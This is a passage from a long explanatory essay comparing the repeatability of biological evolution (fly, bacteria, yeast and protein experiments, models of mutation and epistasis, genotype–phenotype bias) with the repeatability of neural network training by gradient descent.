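Patton and colleagues describe the deletion as an evolutionary dead end, but 215 generations is too short to show that the dead end is permanent. The deletion is also an extreme case, because a later mutation can sometimes restore a gene that a small change has disabled but can't readily recreate one that is gone.

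### Flies that evolved back

Fruit flies provide one of the clearest examples of selection overriding history. *Beyond fixation* (Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on fly populations that descended from one original population and had spent hundreds of generations on one of two breeding schedules. One schedule has a new generation every 10 days, which favours flies that develop fast and reproduce early. The other has a new generation every 28 days, which favours later reproduction. The researchers switched ten populations from each schedule to the other.

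The flies that moved to the fast schedule evolved for about 182 generations, and those that moved to the slow one for about 65. Both groups came to match the long-established populations on their new schedule in how quickly they developed and how their death rates changed with age.

Their genomes converged too. Arnold and colleagues tracked about 1.4 million sites where the flies' DNA varied. At nearly 600,000 of them, the two groups changed differently, mostly in opposite directions. Many of these sites probably changed only because they were close to others under selection, since neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together. By the end, no site differed significantly between the populations that had switched and those long established on the same schedule. But the test counted only differences of at least 0.3 in a variant's frequency, so there may still be many smaller ones.

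Standing variation, the genetic differences that already exist within a population when selection changes, probably explains this repeatability. Lenski's populations each started from a clone and depended on new mutations, which differed from flask to flask. The flies had inherited a common stock of genetic variants, so selection could act on the same ones in every population.

Replicate populations are more likely to use the same variant if they all start with many copies of it. Suppose a population of 1,500 flies carries about 3,000 copies of a gene, and 1% of these, or 30 copies, are a variant that selection now favours. Suppose also that each copy of the variant has a 10% chance of leaving descendants that last. A new mutation, present in a single copy, would succeed in only 10% of populations. With 30 copies whose fates are independent, at least one would succeed in about 96% of populations,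 so nearly all the replicates would end up using the same variant.

Sexual reproduction also helps. Flies reshuffle their genes each generation, so useful variants from different individuals can come together in one descendant. Lenski's bacteria never exchange genes, so they cannot combine mutations this way.

It was less clear that the fast-breeding flies could evolve back, because they seemed to have lost much of their genetic variation. Arnold and colleagues therefore sequenced one of these populations much more deeply. Of the sites that had responded to selection in the experiment, 214,247 had appeared not to vary in this population. The deeper sequencing reliably detected rare variants at 24,004 of them.

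At ordinary sequencing depth, 38,227 of the responding sites had shown no variation in any of the ten fast-breeding populations. After 65 generations on the slow schedule, variants at all of these sites were detectable in at least six of the ten populations, and 71.6% were detectable in all ten. Their average frequency had reached about 25%. Some of this agreement is expected because the researchers chose sites that had responded strongly across the populations. Most of the responding sites, about 94%, already had detectable variation at the start.

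Arnold and colleagues' working hypothesis is that selection itself kept the rare variants from disappearing. A variant that helps a fly reproduce early may harm it in some other way, so that neither version of the gene is best overall. Whether or not this hypothesis is correct, the flies' convergence is good evidence that evolution is repeatable, but only for populations that share a stock of variants. Populations that had lost the variants they needed might not have been able to evolve back.

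### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | How the populations came to differ | Fitness or selected trait | Genetic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral proteins (Xie and colleagues) | Long separate evolution | All 24 gained the selected binding | 92% of changes differed between starting proteins |
| Lactose (Karkare and colleagues) | Early mutations during the experiment | Equal fitness | *lacI* mutation undetectable in 8 of 24 |
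| Heat, then cold (Batarseh and colleagues) | Two ways of adapting to heat | 6.4% and 1.0% above the original ancestor | Similarity of 0.18 within types and 0.06 between them |
| Tubes and flasks (Patton and colleagues) | One deleted gene | 1.04 without the gene in tubes, 1.29 to 1.40 in the other groups | Similar early mutations in flasks |
| Flies (Arnold and colleagues) | Opposite breeding schedules | Death rates and development converged | No large differences in the frequency of variants |

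The time that populations have spent apart explains part of the disagreement. Wild *E. coli* strains differ far more than laboratory populations that recently shared an ancestor. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* compares the two kinds of difference by evolving four wild strains, and versions of each with one of three added mutations, for 2,000 generations in four environments. In two environments, the original strain had a larger effect on final fitness than adaptation did. The added mutations had little effect on their own, though in two environments their effect depended on the strain that carried them. Blount and colleagues likewise found that selection is less able to make populations converge when they have been apart longer or have lived in more distinct environments.

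But time apart can't explain why losing one gene held back the bacteria in tubes. *Tell Me Where You’ve Been and I’ll Tell You How You’ll Evolve*, a commentary on experiments of this kind, suggests that it also matters whether the old and new selection pressures act on the same or interacting genes. A past change in an unrelated process may not affect adaptation to the new environment. Losing *fimA* mattered in the tubes because the best way to adapt there depended on that gene. *rpoB* encodes part of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, so a mutation in it can affect the activity of many other genes and therefore the value of many later mutations.

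Even when history rules out one route, populations may reach the same final fitness if another route is equally good. The bacteria growing on lactose had such a route, but those without *fimA* apparently did not, or at least did not find it within 215 generations. The old route remained open to the flies because they still carried the variants it required.

The length of an experiment also matters, because a gap between populations may still be closing when the researchers measure it. Batarseh and colleagues acknowledge that their populations might converge if they evolved in the cold for longer than 1,000 generations. After about 12 generations on the slow schedule, the flies' death rates were still very different from those of the long-established populations, but by about 51 generations there was no significant difference.

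## What decides whether a search process repeats its outcome?

Experiments differ in their organisms, environments and length, so it is hard to tell from the results alone why only some outcomes repeated. A mathematical model lets biologists change one cause at a time. The simplest useful model covers only the first beneficial mutation to take over a population, and gives the probability that two replicate populations will share it. Most of the causes in this model have a counterpart in neural network training.

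### Selection against noise

Drift eliminates most beneficial mutations while they are still rare. In a large population, a mutation with a small fitness advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading to the whole population. A mutation that raises fitness by 5% therefore disappears about nine times in ten.

Selection outweighs this noise more when the population is larger or the mutation's advantage is greater. In a population of 100, a mutation with an advantage of 0.1% has about a 1.1% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a mutation with no effect. In a population of one million, the same advantage makes a mutation about 2,000 times as likely to take over as one with no effect. Large replicate populations will therefore reliably accumulate helpful mutations, while small ones will change mostly by chance.

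Reliable improvement does not mean that two populations will improve in the same way. Das and Krug (2022), in *Unpredictable repeatability in molecular evolution*, consider populations in which selection is strong but mutations are so rare that one beneficial mutation has time to take over before the next appears. If mutation *i* arises at rate μ_i and has a small advantage s_i, the probability that it takes over first is:

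p_i = μ_i s_i / Σ μ_j s_j

The sum runs over all the beneficial mutations available. Both replicates start with mutation *i* with probability p_i², so the probability that they start with the same mutation is:

P(agree) = Σ p_i²

Suppose three mutations are available, with advantages of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. If they arise equally often, their probabilities of taking over first are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and two replicates agree with probability 0.50² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. The table also includes cases where one mutation arises ten times as often as the others.

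| | Advantage | All equally frequent | First ten times as frequent | Second ten times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mutation | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Second mutation | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.77 |
| Third mutation | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.08 |
| Two replicates agree | | 0.375 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

When the first mutation becomes ten times as frequent, agreement rises from 0.375 to about 0.83, even though no mutation is more beneficial than before. When the second becomes more frequent instead, agreement also rises, but most replicates now start with a mutation only half as good as the best one. So a repeated outcome is not necessarily the best one available.

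Doubling all three advantages would not change the probabilities, because the factor of two cancels out. In this model, how often replicates agree depends on how unequal the mutations' advantages are. In larger populations, or with higher mutation rates, several beneficial mutations spread at once and compete. The most beneficial ones tend to win, so replicates agree more often than the formula predicts.

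### How many solutions there are

If *n* beneficial mutations are equally good and equally frequent, two replicate populations start with the same one with probability 1/*n*. Das and Krug conservatively estimate that a bacterial population has several thousand beneficial mutations available. With 3,000 equal ones, the probability would be 1 in 3,000.

Real mutations differ in their benefits, which are commonly assumed to follow an exponential distribution, with small benefits common and larger ones steadily rarer. The average probability that two populations agree on the next mutation is then 2/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of beneficial mutations available. This is nearly twice the 1/*n* for equal benefits, but still tiny when *n* is in the thousands. That helps explain why Lenski's populations rarely share exact mutations.

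Replicates can still agree often when many mutations are available, if a few of those mutations are far more beneficial than the rest. Das and Krug study distributions in which the chance of a benefit larger than *s* falls roughly as 1/s^α, so a smaller α makes extreme benefits more common. For α below 1, the average probability that two replicates agree approaches 1 − α as the number of mutations grows. With α = 0.5, they would agree half the time on average, even with infinitely many mutations available.

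That average predicts individual cases poorly. Two organisms whose mutations follow the same distribution can differ greatly in repeatability, because it depends heavily on how much better the best one or two mutations happen to be than the rest. A biologist who finds that evolution is highly repeatable in one bacterium cannot assume the same of a close relative.

Das and Krug applied their analysis to earlier measurements of 48 beneficial mutations in TEM-1 β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from some antibiotics, at four concentrations of the antibiotic cefotaxime. At the lowest concentration, the probability of agreement was small and roughly what an exponential distribution would give. At the three higher concentrations, the probability was larger and varied more between random subsets of the mutations. Higher concentrations widened the differences between the mutations, so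 stronger selection can make evolution more repeatable by changing the mutations' relative benefits. The estimates of α are rough because they are based on only 48 mutations.

The number of solutions also depends on the level of description. Suppose the first two mutations in the table, with advantages of 0.10 and 0.05, are in the same gene. If all three mutations arise equally often, that gene is the first to change with probability 0.75. Two replicates then agree on the gene with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, compared with 0.375 for the exact mutation. If both genes affect the same trait in the same way, the replicates will always agree on the trait.

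Grouping two outcomes with probabilities p₁ and p₂ can never reduce agreement between runs, because (p₁ + p₂)² is at least p₁² + p₂². High agreement at a coarse level may therefore mean only that the categories are broad. To show that a process favours certain genes, biologists compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected if mutations fell at random, as researchers did for Lenski's populations. The same caution applies to neural networks that agree only in having a low loss.

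### When an early step closes off later ones

The formula covers only the first mutation. Epistasis can make a different first step matter in the long run, and a small landscape shows how often populations then end up in different places. Capital letters stand for the mutated versions of two genes:

| Genotype | Fitness |
|---|---|
| ab (ancestor) | 1.00 |
| Ab | 1.06 |
| aB | 1.03 |
| AB | 1.01 |

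Ab and aB are both peaks, because adding the second mutation to either lowers fitness. If the mutations arise equally often, A takes over first with probability 0.06/(0.06 + 0.03) = 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. About a third of the populations get stuck at a fitness of 1.03, and two replicates end on the same peak with probability 4/9 + 1/9, or about 56%.

As Blount and colleagues point out, an early mutation can change not only how useful later mutations are (*s* in the formula) but also how often they arise (μ).

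Epistasis does not always make evolution less repeatable. *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues, 2006) studied five mutations that together make a version of β-lactamase about 100,000 times as effective against cefotaxime. A bacterium could in principle acquire the five one at a time in 120 different orders. The researchers measured resistance for the different combinations and counted an order as accessible to selection only if every step increased resistance.

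Only 18 of the 120 paths increased resistance at every step, because four of the five mutations failed to increase it in some combinations. Many of the 18 were also very unlikely, because some of their steps were much less beneficial than the alternatives. Weinreich and colleagues concluded that protein evolution may be largely reproducible.

Their result applies only to the route between a starting point and an endpoint that the researchers chose in advance. They considered only the shortest paths, in which a bacterium acquires each of the five mutations once and never loses it. A real population could take a detour through some other mutation or end up with a different resistant enzyme. In the small landscape above, epistasis creates two peaks and leaves only one way to reach each. Epistasis can therefore make the route to a given endpoint more repeatable while making the endpoint less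 repeatable.

### Predictable fitness from unpredictable mutations

A search can make predictable progress overall even when its details are random. Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues (2014) reported such a case in *Global epistasis makes adaptation predictable despite sequence-level stochasticity*. They founded ten populations from each of 64 closely related yeast strains and let all 640 evolve for 500 generations.

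Strains that started out less fit gained more fitness. When the researchers sequenced 104 evolved clones, they found that a clone's founding strain made no detectable difference to which genes had mutated. This is evidence against the explanation that strains gained different amounts because their existing mutations determined which genes could still be improved. The researchers then combined mutations in different ways and found that a beneficial mutation helped less in a strain that was already fit. Which mutations had made the strain fit hardly seemed to matter, as the hypothesis of global epistasis predicts.

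Such a rule makes fitness converge. Suppose every population covers 20% of its remaining distance to a fitness of 1.50 in each 100 generations. Two populations that start at 1.00 and 1.20 will reach about 1.45 and 1.47 after 1,000 generations. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02, and this result doesn't depend on which mutations occur.

Global epistasis helps explain why replicate populations are so often more alike in fitness than in their genes. Exceptions include Batarseh and colleagues' heat-adapted *E. coli* and Ara+1, a population that lagged behind the others in Lenski's experiment. Global epistasis makes populations converge only on the quantity that selection acts on, so we can't infer from it how they would perform in another environment.

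### Traits that many sequences produce

In the table of three mutations, raising the frequency of one affected agreement more than most realistic changes in its benefit would have. The physicist Ard Louis argues in *Contingency, convergence and hyper-astronomical numbers in biological evolution* (2016) that differences in frequency may explain some convergence in nature.

Louis starts by asking why separate lineages often evolve similar traits when there are so many possible DNA sequences. Single copies of every possible sequence 125 base pairs long would together have more mass than the observable universe, according to The Faraday Institute's *Evolution, Algorithms, and Convergence* (2025), a summary of his talk. With that many possibilities, a second run of evolution should practically never find the same sequence.

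Louis attributes repeated outcomes partly to the genotype–phenotype map, the relation between genetic sequences and the traits they produce. Many sequences can produce the same trait, and some traits are produced by vastly more sequences than others. Random mutations produce those traits far more often, so separate lineages are likely to find them repeatedly, whether or not a better trait exists among the rare ones.

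*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a computer model of how proteins assemble into larger complexes. Each genome was a string of zeros and ones that described up to 16 kinds of square tile and which of their edges would stick together. The tiles then assembled into a flat shape. In populations of 100 genomes, selection favoured shapes made of exactly 16 tiles. All 13,079,255 such shapes had the same fitness, so selection did not favour any one of them over another.

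Only 17 of these shapes look the same after a quarter turn, but they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over in the simulations. By the formula for agreement, they alone give two independent runs at least a 1 in 190 chance of arriving at the same shape. If every shape had been equally likely, the chance would have been 1 in 13 million.

Symmetric shapes are common because they are easy to describe. A shape with four identical quarters can use the same few tiles over and over, so only a small part of the genome has to take particular values and the rest is free to vary. Many more genomes therefore produce it. Johnston and colleagues express the general idea as an upper limit on the probability that a random genome produces trait *x*:

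P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

Here *K* measures the trait's complexity, roughly the length of its shortest description, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the map. If *a* is 1, adding ten units to that length lowers the limit by a factor of about 1,000. Complex traits therefore cannot be common, but simple traits can also be rare, because the formula sets only an upper limit.

They found the same pattern in real molecules. An RNA strand of 30 letters can fold into about 3 million different structures. A database of natural RNA strands of that length contained only 17,603 of these structures, most of them simple. The more common a structure was among random sequences, the more common it was in the database, with a correlation of 0.71. For strands of 100 letters, whose structures the researchers compared only in broad outline, the correlation was 0.92. *The structure of the genotype–phenotype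 map strongly constrains the evolution of non-coding RNA* (Dingle, Schaper and Louis, 2015) suggests that such bias may explain why the hammerhead ribozyme, a small RNA that cuts itself, has evolved repeatedly.

Selection still matters in this account because it preserves structures that are useful enough, but the bias determines which useful structures are available to select from. Conway Morris instead explains convergence by arguing that life has few good solutions. Louis's account allows that there may be many, most of which evolution is very unlikely to find.

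It is unclear how far the explanation extends beyond molecules. Johnston and colleagues accept that the bias may be weak for traits that depend on many genes in populations with plenty of existing variation. The fruit flies that evolved back to their old breeding schedules are probably an example. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found a similar preference for simplicity in biomorphs, the branching figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins designed as a simple model of how bodies develop. But it acknowledges that evidence from real development will be harder to get, because biologists cannot list every body a genome might build the way they can list the folds of a short RNA strand.

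Laboratory work supports the claim that the supply of mutations can steer adaptation. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which biologists altered the machinery that copies DNA in *E. coli*, changing which kinds of mutation were common. Strains that produced more of the kinds usually rare in the species had access to a wider range of beneficial mutations. In strains that exaggerated the species' usual bias, the number of beneficial mutations fell by up to a factor of ten. The paper also reports a study of reconstructed ancestral proteins that bind to DNA. Mutations were much more likely to produce some binding preferences than others, and the more likely ones included those that later evolved.

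### Does the same bias affect neural networks?

A network's weights are loosely analogous to a genotype, and the function it computes is analogous to a phenotype, where the function is the network's output for every possible input. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function. If some functions have far more settings than others, training might repeatedly find those functions for the same reason that evolution repeatedly finds symmetric shapes.

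In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) trained networks many times with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual batch-by-batch training method, and recorded how often each function appeared. They then estimated how often each function would appear if they chose weights at random and kept only the networks that fit the training data. The two sets of probabilities matched well. The researchers concluded that the map from weights to functions mainly determines what a network learns, and that the training method is a secondary influence.

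*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) examined small networks that took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Most of these are complex, with no description shorter than a list of all 128 answers, but random weights tended to produce simple functions. The researchers could weaken this preference by changing how widely the initial weights varied. They could then predict which functions training would find by combining the strength of the preference with each function's fit to the data.

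The repeatability of training depends on how probability is spread among the functions that fit the training data. If one function has 90% of the probability, two runs will learn the same function at least 81% of the time, even though their weights differ. If ten functions are equally likely, two runs will agree only 10% of the time. A general preference for simplicity is therefore not enough to make training repeatable, because several functions that fit the data may be about equally simple.

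The match between training and random choice may also not extend to the networks people use. In their 2021 tests, Mingard and colleagues counted networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on a small set of test images, so those networks could have differed on other images. They also found smaller differences between training and random choice that depended on the training settings. The 2025 experiments could cover every possible input only because there were just 128. No one can list the functions a large language model might compute. The 2025 results also show that the preference for simplicity depends on how the network is built and initialised.

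Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, challenge the idea that the training method is secondary. They compared networks trained by gradient descent with networks whose random weights happened to fit a small training set perfectly. Making the networks wider improved performance on new data for the trained networks but not the random ones, and they attributed this benefit to gradient descent. When they made the networks deeper, trained and random networks behaved alike, as Mingard and colleagues would expect. So how much the training method matters may depend on which feature of the network one varies.

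More recently, Skriloff (2026) looked for the effect in a changing environment. For *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, Skriloff trained small networks alternately on two functions with the same 128 inputs. In biological models of this kind, a population copes better with the change if many genotypes produce the traits it needs. Skriloff chose 27 pairs of functions that varied in how many weight settings produced them, how complex they were and how often the two functions gave different outputs, and ran 9,720 trials.

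The number of weight settings explained at most 0.03% of the variation in how well the networks performed. The share of inputs on which the two functions differed explained 94% of the variation in how close the networks came to learning both. Skriloff suggests that a population can spread over many genotypes at once, whereas a training run has only one setting of the weights at a time.

Skriloff's result does not refute Mingard and colleagues, because the two studies asked different questions. Skriloff gave the networks the right answer for every input, so only one function was correct at any time, and tested how well they could switch to a new one. Mingard and colleagues asked which function a network learns when the data leave several possible. Skriloff's result still shows that a quantity with a large effect in evolutionary models can have almost none in a similar network experiment.

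### Are good solutions within reach of most starting points?

The landscape with genotypes Ab and aB had two peaks, and a population on the lower one had no way up. Real genomes have far more than two places that can mutate, and some of these may provide a way round. Suppose there is a third mutation, C, with these effects:

| Genotype | Fitness without C | Fitness with C |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 | 1.02 |
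| Ab | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| aB | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| AB | 1.01 | 1.05 |

A population at aB can now acquire C (1.04), then acquire A (1.05), and then lose B (1.07), and each step raises its fitness. A population at Ab reaches the same genotype by acquiring C alone. The third mutation leaves the landscape with one peak instead of two, so the outcome no longer depends on whether A or B came first.

More dimensions make such escapes more likely, other things being equal. A genotype is a peak only if none of its neighbours is fitter. A sequence of 10 DNA letters has 30 neighbours that differ by one letter, since each letter can change to three others. If each neighbour independently had a 5% chance of being fitter, about 21% of these sequences would be peaks. For sequences of 30 letters, which have 90 neighbours, the figure would be about 1%. Real neighbours are not independent, and the chance of finding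 a fitter one falls as a population climbs, so the calculation only shows the direction of the effect.

If most sequences with a given trait are one mutation away from others with the same trait, these sequences can form a large connected network. Through neutral mutations, which don't change fitness, a population can drift across this network without losing the trait. It can then come within one mutation of many traits it could not have reached directly from where it started.

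Biologists can now check this against measurements. For *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou and colleagues edited the *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks, and measured the fitness of more than 260,000 versions in the presence of the drug. The landscape had 514 peaks, but Li and colleagues report that many uphill paths led to the highest fitness without crossing a deep valley. Studies of stretches of DNA that control gene activity have found similar landscapes.

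Populations in these landscapes can easily reach good solutions, but they may reach different ones. Papkou and colleagues found that many starting points had uphill paths to several different peaks, so chance had a large influence on where a population ended up. Li and colleagues conclude more generally that ruggedness may make populations' destinations unpredictable more than it traps them. They caution that each mapped landscape applies to one host, one environment and one way of measuring fitness. Even a map of 260,000 versions of a gene covers only a few of the gene's positions.

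Drifting across a neutral network can also speed up adaptation while making its outcome less repeatable. In an experiment that Li and colleagues describe, biologists let some populations of *E. coli* accumulate mutations in a gene for a yellow fluorescent protein without changing what the protein did. They then selected for green fluorescence. The populations with these hidden mutations evolved faster and became fitter than populations without them. They also evolved in more varied ways, whereas the others tended to arrive at the same few changes.

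Neural networks also seem to have connected regions of low loss, which Skriloff likens to the neutral networks of biology. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018), Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues looked for paths between the weights of pairs of separately trained networks. The loss was high along the straight line between each pair, but they found simple curves along which it stayed low, so valleys that had appeared separate were parts of one connected region.

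Connected regions of low loss may help explain why training reliably reaches a low loss from different random starts. They give less reason to expect the trained networks to behave the same way. Garipov and colleagues found that networks at different points in such a region made different enough mistakes that averaging their predictions improved accuracy.

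## How far does gradient descent resemble natural selection, and where does the likeness fail?

Findings about evolution carry over to neural networks only to the extent that training works like selection. Over a single small step, the two are mathematically close. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande described how selection changes the average traits of a population from one generation to the next:

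Δz̄ = Gβ

Here z̄ is a list of average traits, such as body length and leg length, and Δz̄ is the change in them. The selection gradient β shows how steeply the logarithm of average fitness rises with each average trait. G is a table of how much heritable variation each trait has and how strongly the traits vary together. Gradient descent has a similar form:

Δθ = −η∇L

θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss and η for the step size. The minus sign appears because training lowers the loss, while selection raises fitness.

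The link is easiest to see for a single trait. Suppose the variants x in a population spread normally around an average θ with variance σ², and each leaves offspring in proportion to exp(sF(x)), where F measures performance and s is the strength of selection. If σ is small, F is nearly a straight line across the population, with some slope g. Multiplying the bell curve of variants by their numbers of offspring gives:

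exp(−(x − θ)²/2σ²) × exp(sg(x − θ)) ∝ exp(−(x − θ − sσ²g)²/2σ²)

The result is the same bell curve, shifted by sσ²g. For example, with σ = 0.1, s = 2 and a slope g of 3, the average moves by 0.06. With many traits that vary equally and independently, the average moves by about sσ²∇F. If F is the negative of the loss, this is gradient descent with a step size of sσ². The average moves because variants on the uphill side leave more offspring, without any organism calculating the slope.

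Traits often vary together. Suppose body length and leg length each have a heritable variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, and selection favours longer bodies (β = 0.1) but does not act on legs. Average body length then rises by 0.1 and average leg length by 0.08. Without the covariance, average leg length would not change. Because G, the matrix of these variances and covariances, reflects a population's past, two populations with the same average traits can respond differently to the same selection. This is contingency in the sense of causal dependence. Training programs often rescale the gradient too, but the developer chooses the rule and can apply it in every run.

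The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank fits natural selection, stochastic gradient descent and several other methods into one formula, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The force f is the slope of performance, M rescales the movement, b adds effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. Processes that share this formula can still reach different outcomes if they differ in M, b or ξ.

### Does mutation follow the gradient?

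The derivation above concerns the average of a population, but a single network can also follow the gradient by mutation. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a procedure that adds a small random number with variance σ² to every weight at each step. It keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by ΔL, it keeps the change with probability exp(−kΔL), where a larger k makes the test stricter.

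For very small mutations, the weights move on average exactly as in gradient descent with a step size of kσ²/2. If the program rejects every increase in loss, the average movement still points straight downhill, but its size no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues found a similar match in simulations with small but finite mutations.

The match holds for the average over many runs from the same starting weights. Two methods can have the same average path but very different repeatability, which depends on how far individual runs scatter around that average. The result also covers only a single copy of a network. More complicated schemes, such as populations of networks that exchange information, do not necessarily follow simple gradient descent.

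Some alignment researchers have argued that natural selection is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent under certain conditions. In the simplest version, a parent has two slightly mutated offspring, and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, so without selection they would cancel out on average. Selection favours those that increase fitness, so the average step points up the fitness gradient.

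This argument assumes a fixed fitness function, a genome made of continuously varying numbers, tiny mutations and no exchange of genes. It extends to larger populations if each mutation either spreads to every member or disappears before the next one arises. It also extends to populations that exchange genes if the genes eventually mix throughout the population, which rules out the formation of new species.

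Critics object that the conclusion follows too easily, because almost any local search will follow the slope on average if only the slope distinguishes one direction from another. They also point out that the noise is different. In stochastic gradient descent, it comes from which examples are in a batch. Suppose each example pushes two weights in the same direction, but the pushes cancel over the whole dataset. A random batch will still move the two weights together, whereas random mutations would move them independently.

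The assumptions also exclude much of what happens in real populations. Even in Lenski's flasks, lineages compete, coexist and change each other's chances of success. Defenders of the argument accept most of these limits and regard it as a useful simplification. The argument holds for one small step, but whether outcomes repeat depends on very many steps, and the differences it leaves out can accumulate over them.

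### Blind steps and computed steps

A random mutation of many weights is usually nearly perpendicular to the gradient. If the mutation changes each of *d* weights by about σ, its length is about σ√d, but its component along the gradient is typically only about σ. The cosine of the angle between the mutation and the gradient is therefore typically about 1/√d. For a million weights the cosine is about 0.001, so the angle is typically within about 0.06 degrees of a right angle.

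Selection can reject mutations that go uphill, but it cannot remove the sideways part of those it keeps. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, calculated what this costs. Producing more offspring and keeping the best one helps only a little, since 100 offspring give less than eight times as much progress per generation as one. The cost compared with gradient descent depends on how the loss curves in different directions:

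slowdown ≈ 2π × (sum of the curvatures ÷ largest curvature)

If a million directions were equally curved, mutation would be millions of times slower than gradient descent. In neural networks, however, a few directions curve sharply and most are nearly flat. Whitelam describes the curvature of the *k*th direction as proportional to 1/k^a, with *a* between about 0.8 and 1.3. With *a* at 1.3, mutation would be at most about 25 times slower, however large the network. With *a* at 0.8 and a billion weights, it would be about 2,000 times slower. These estimates are rough because they assume a simple bowl-shaped loss surface, which real networks need not have.

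Movement in a flat direction barely changes the loss, but it can make runs differ. Suppose a network has two weights, *x* and *y*, and its loss is x², so *y* has no effect on it. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0.3, gradient descent brings *x* to 0 and leaves *y* at 0.3 every time. Mutation and selection also bring *x* close to 0, but *y* drifts to a different value in each run. If *y* affects behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, the mutated networks will behave differently from one another on those inputs despite having almost the same loss.

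Computing the gradient should therefore make training more repeatable than evolution when the runs start from the same weights. The mathematics behind this is solid, but Kwok and colleagues found that tiny differences early in training can still grow. Gradient descent does not correct *y* either. Two runs that start with *y* at 0.3 and −0.5 stay 0.8 apart, unless the developer adds something that pulls unused weights such as *y* towards zero.

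A computed gradient also removes the luck of which mutation comes first. In the invented landscape from the previous section, mutation A raised fitness from 1.00 to 1.06 and B raised it to 1.03, but both together gave only 1.01. Suppose that A and B could instead vary continuously from 0 to 1:

F = 1 + 0.06A + 0.03B − 0.08AB

A program that follows the gradient from zero at first raises both A and B. Once A passes 0.375, increasing B lowers fitness, so B falls back to zero while A keeps rising. Every run reaches the higher peak. If the runs start at random points instead, some begin close enough to the lower peak to end up there.

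| Search | Runs ending on the lower peak | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation and selection from the ancestor | 33% | 56% |
| Following the gradient from the ancestor | 0% | 100% |
| Following the gradient from random points | 20% | 69% |

### Parts that work only together

A beneficial mutation can spread by selection, but one that is useful only in combination with a second mutation has to survive by luck until the second appears. In Ara−3, the first step towards growth on citrate was harmful for thousands of generations. Some alignment researchers have suggested that gradient descent can build mechanisms whose parts are useless alone, because it changes all the weights at once. Others reply that gradient descent also requires each change to help, although the changes are much smaller.

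Gradient descent can build two interdependent parts at the same time if a trace of each already exists, and random initial weights usually provide that trace. Suppose a network's performance is the product of two weights, xy. If both start at exactly zero, changing either one alone makes no difference, so both slopes are zero and neither weight changes. If both start at 0.01, each has a slope of 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, both grow by 10% per step and reach 1 in about 49 steps.

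This difference could affect repeatability in either direction. A capability is less likely to depend on a rare earlier event, so more runs should acquire it. But more mechanisms may be within reach, so the runs may acquire it in different ways. In the example, two weights that both start at −0.01 grow to −1 instead of 1, but their product is the same. We cannot tell from this argument alone which effect is larger in real networks.

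### One run or a whole population

A population contains many variants at once, while a training run has only one set of weights. Competition between beneficial mutations makes replicate populations more alike. Recombination and a shared stock of variants probably had the same effect in the fruit flies. Ordinary gradient descent has no counterpart to recombination, although developers sometimes merge the weights of finished models.

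Averaging the gradient over a batch of examples reduces random noise, somewhat as a large population does in evolution. If the examples are independent, a batch 100 times as large reduces the noise in the gradient tenfold. On this difference alone, training should be less repeatable than evolution in the flies, but it may be more repeatable than evolution in bacteria that never exchange genes. This judgement is tentative because it depends on the batch size and on how much the loss surface magnifies small differences.

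Populations can also split. If a network's loss surface sloped downward in two directions, a population spread across it would probably divide into two groups, as most of Lenski's populations did. A single training run can follow only one of those slopes, so two runs could reach different outcomes where one population would have kept both.

DNA that copies itself, such as the element that may have held back Ara+1, is another source of divergence in evolution. Some genes in sexual species spread even though they harm the organism, because they get into more than half of its eggs or sperm. Weights in ordinary training do not copy themselves, which makes training more repeatable, though probably only slightly.

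### Where the search starts

Unlike Lenski's populations, separate training runs usually start from different random weights. This certainly makes the final weights less alike and may make behaviour less alike too. In the two-peak example, random starting points reduced agreement from 100% to 69%. Their effect in real networks depends partly on whether the map from weights to functions favours the same function in every run.

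Random initial weights are not much like a varied set of ancestors, though. Bacterial populations from different environments have different adaptations, whereas untrained networks have not adapted to anything. In Travisano and colleagues' terms, differences between random initial weights are closer to chance than to history.

Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further, is closer to Lenski's design than training from scratch is, because runs that start from the same model share an ancestor. Considering only this difference, fine-tuning should be the more repeatable of the two. But, as with Lenski's populations, we cannot tell from such runs alone how much their agreement depends on the shared ancestor.

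### Changing environments and shared data

Organisms alter the environment that selects them. They use up food, release waste that others can eat, and become predators or competitors. A small difference between two populations can therefore change the selection pressures on each and grow larger. In ordinary training on a fixed set of text, the designers set the loss, and the data stay the same as the model improves. This probably makes training more repeatable than evolution.

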